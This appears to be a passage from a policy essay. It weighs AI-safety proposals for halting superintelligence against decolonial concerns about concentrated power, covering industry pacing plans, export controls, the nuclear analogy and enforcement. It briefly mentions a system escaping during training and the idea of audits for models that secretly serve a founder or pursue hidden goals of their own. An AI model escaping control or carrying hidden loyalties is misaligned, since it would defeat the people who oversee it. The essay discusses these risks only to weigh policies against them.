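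The literary scholar James O'Sullivan is more hostile. In *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, he calls predictions of superintelligence "less a warning about machines than a strategy for power". But he also proposes making developers show that their systems are safe before deployment, and limiting the most dangerous AI research through international agreements. Yudkowsky and Soares might say that a check before deployment comes too late, since a dangerous system could escape while its developers were training or testing it. Even so, the research limits O'Sullivan proposes are close to what the 2025 statement calls for.

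### Proposals from inside the industry

By 2026, some of the people building the most capable AI systems were also asking to slow down. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI research.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei proposed legislation that would require risk assessments and outside testing, place evaluators inside the laboratories, and let governments block risky training. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. He also announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks. In *Reacting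 to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the delay and estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.

OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that AI labs agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and raise that limit only after showing adequate safeguards (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, November 2026). They said they would rather never build superintelligence than give up human control.

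A critic of concentrated power has reason to be wary of such promises, because a company's commitment to itself may not last if its investors and staff want something else. O'Sullivan recalls that when OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who followed. Altman returned and board members resigned.

Axios reported in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) that the White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. Sacks is not a decolonial critic, but his suspicion is similar to theirs. One way to check it is to look at which companies each rule would burden most. Evaluators and tests involve fixed expenses that a giant company can pay more easily than a new rival. A government that could block risky training would mainly restrict the leading companies, because they train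 the most capable systems.

A law like Amodei's would let national governments decide when training could continue, while OpenAI's plan would leave that decision to the laboratories. People elsewhere might have no part in either decision. In Stanford HAI's *Timnit Gebru*, Gebru recalls a Moroccan colleague at Google who tried to get others to act on his government's use of social media to harass citizens and journalists, but nothing changed. She says companies can simply answer, "Sorry, I don’t care about Morocco."

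### Who would enforce a halt

A halt is conceivable only because the industry is so concentrated. One Taiwanese company makes most of the world's most advanced chips, using machines that only one Dutch company sells. Inspectors could watch a few factories and a limited number of very large data centres. If thousands of organisations in every country could make such chips, power would be more widely spread, but a prohibition would be almost impossible to enforce. Open-weight models also spread power and make a prohibition harder to enforce, though on a smaller scale.

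Decolonial critics want to break up the concentrated power that safety writers would use to enforce a halt. Whether the two groups can still cooperate depends on how the halt would be enforced.

If only companies with large legal and security teams could get a licence to train frontier AI, licensing would protect today's leading companies from competition. It could still reduce the danger if the regulator refused unsafe projects. Critics would have good reason to ask who appointed the regulator and whether people outside the licensing country could appeal.

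Export controls spread the burden even less equally, because the country that imposes them can continue its own work. Since November 2026, the United States has required licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). This may slow Chinese companies, but it does not slow American ones. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a rule that would have given 18 allies and partners almost free access to advanced chips and capped sales to most other countries. None of the 18 was in Africa, Latin America or South Asia. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025.

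An agreement between the United States and China would cover most leading AI companies and might be the quickest way to stop them. But other countries have reason for caution, given the history of nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognises five nuclear-weapon states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. In return, the five promised to pursue disarmament, but they still have thousands of warheads. India never joined and has long called the treaty discriminatory.

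Enforcement can be unequal, and it can also rest on false claims. In 2003, the United States and Britain invaded Iraq after claiming that it had weapons of mass destruction, which inspectors never found. Under a halt on superintelligence, a powerful government might say that a data centre in a weaker country was hiding a forbidden project. If nobody else could check the claim, the weaker country would be in danger even if it had complied.

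Many poorer countries have supported bans on nuclear weapons. Latin American states agreed in 1967 to keep their region free of them, and African states made a similar treaty in 1996. In 2017, 122 countries, most of them in the Global South, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons for everyone, while the nuclear-armed states stayed away. This record suggests that many of these governments object more to a ban that exempts the strongest countries than to bans in general.

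The AI Impact Summit, which India hosted in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first in the Global South of a series that began in Britain in 2023 with a summit on AI safety. India organised it around seven themes, including "Safe and Trusted AI" and "Democratizing AI Resources". These themes fit the view that many developing countries worry at least as much about missing AI's benefits as about its dangers. They are not evidence that these countries would reject a prohibition on superintelligence, because a government can want better access to computers for its hospitals and still want nobody to build a machine that could overpower it.

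### What safety writers could offer

A safety writer can reply that a real prohibition on superintelligence would restrict the strongest states first, since their companies are the closest to building it, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty let the strongest states keep their nuclear weapons. A prohibition would also protect countries that cannot stop those companies themselves.

The reply is convincing only if the limit applies to everyone. The nuclear comparison would be accurate if American companies could continue under licence while others had to stop, or if the strongest states promised to accept limits later, as they did with disarmament. Other countries could reasonably insist that inspections begin in the United States and China, and that inspectors report to all members of the agreement.

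A well-designed limit also need not prevent the local uses that decolonial writers value. Under Yudkowsky and Soares's ban, anyone could still own eight of the best chips of 2024 without being monitored. Jacaranda Health's Kiswahili model has seven billion parameters and was further trained on 322 million tokens. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six calculations per parameter for each token, which comes to 1.35 × 10¹⁹ calculations. Eight such chips running at 40 percent of their top speed could finish in little more than an hour. Jacaranda Health might need more chips to serve millions of users, but it could have them if it accepted inspection.

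Countries outside the leading group also have bargaining power. AI hardware needs minerals from Africa and Latin America, and Muldoon and Wu describe governments that have moved to take more control of their minerals. These countries could offer to support a halt in exchange for seats on the inspecting body or guaranteed access to existing medical and educational AI systems. They would have the most leverage before an agreement, because the strongest states might have little reason to reopen it afterwards.

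### Shared aims and shared policies

A halt could succeed and still leave a few companies with enormous power. The supply chain that Muldoon and Wu describe already exists without superintelligence, and the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe might need only systems that do most jobs more cheaply than people. A policy that spread power more widely could also make AI takeover more likely. If a government split one leading AI company into five, each might neglect safety to beat the other four.

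| Policy | Likely effect on takeover risk | Likely effect on concentrated power |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibiting superintelligence in every country | Lowers it, if inspectors can verify compliance | Leaves existing companies in place |
| Licensing the largest training projects | Lowers it, if the regulator refuses unsafe ones | Increases it, if only today's leaders qualify |
| Chip export controls | Uncertain, if the exporting country keeps racing | Increases it in the exporting country's favour |
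| Splitting up AI companies | May raise it by adding competitors | Reduces it |
| Outside checks for hidden loyalties in AI systems | Lowers it | Helps to prevent a seizure of power |
| Bargaining rights for data workers | Little direct effect | Reduces it |
| Small systems for defined local tasks | Little direct effect | Reduces it, if communities control them |

Checks for hidden loyalties are the clearest example of a policy that serves both aims. A test that can detect a model secretly serving its company's founder might also detect one secretly pursuing goals of its own. But if the company chose the auditors and kept their findings private, people elsewhere would have to trust the company they wanted to restrain.

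Gebru's preference for a decentralised base of expertise is also compatible with a halt, because it doesn't require more companies to build AGI. Researchers in many countries could develop small systems for known purposes while an international agreement stopped everyone from building superintelligence. A government with a limited budget would still have to divide its money between inspectors to enforce the agreement and local researchers.

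Critics and safety writers could also trade support for measures that matter mainly to one side. A union of data workers could back inspections of the largest data centres if safety organisations backed its right to bargain with the companies that own them. They could do this without the union believing that AI might kill everyone or the safety organisations accepting the theory of coloniality. Both would have to keep supporting the agreement after getting what they wanted, which would be hardest for the side whose demand was met first.
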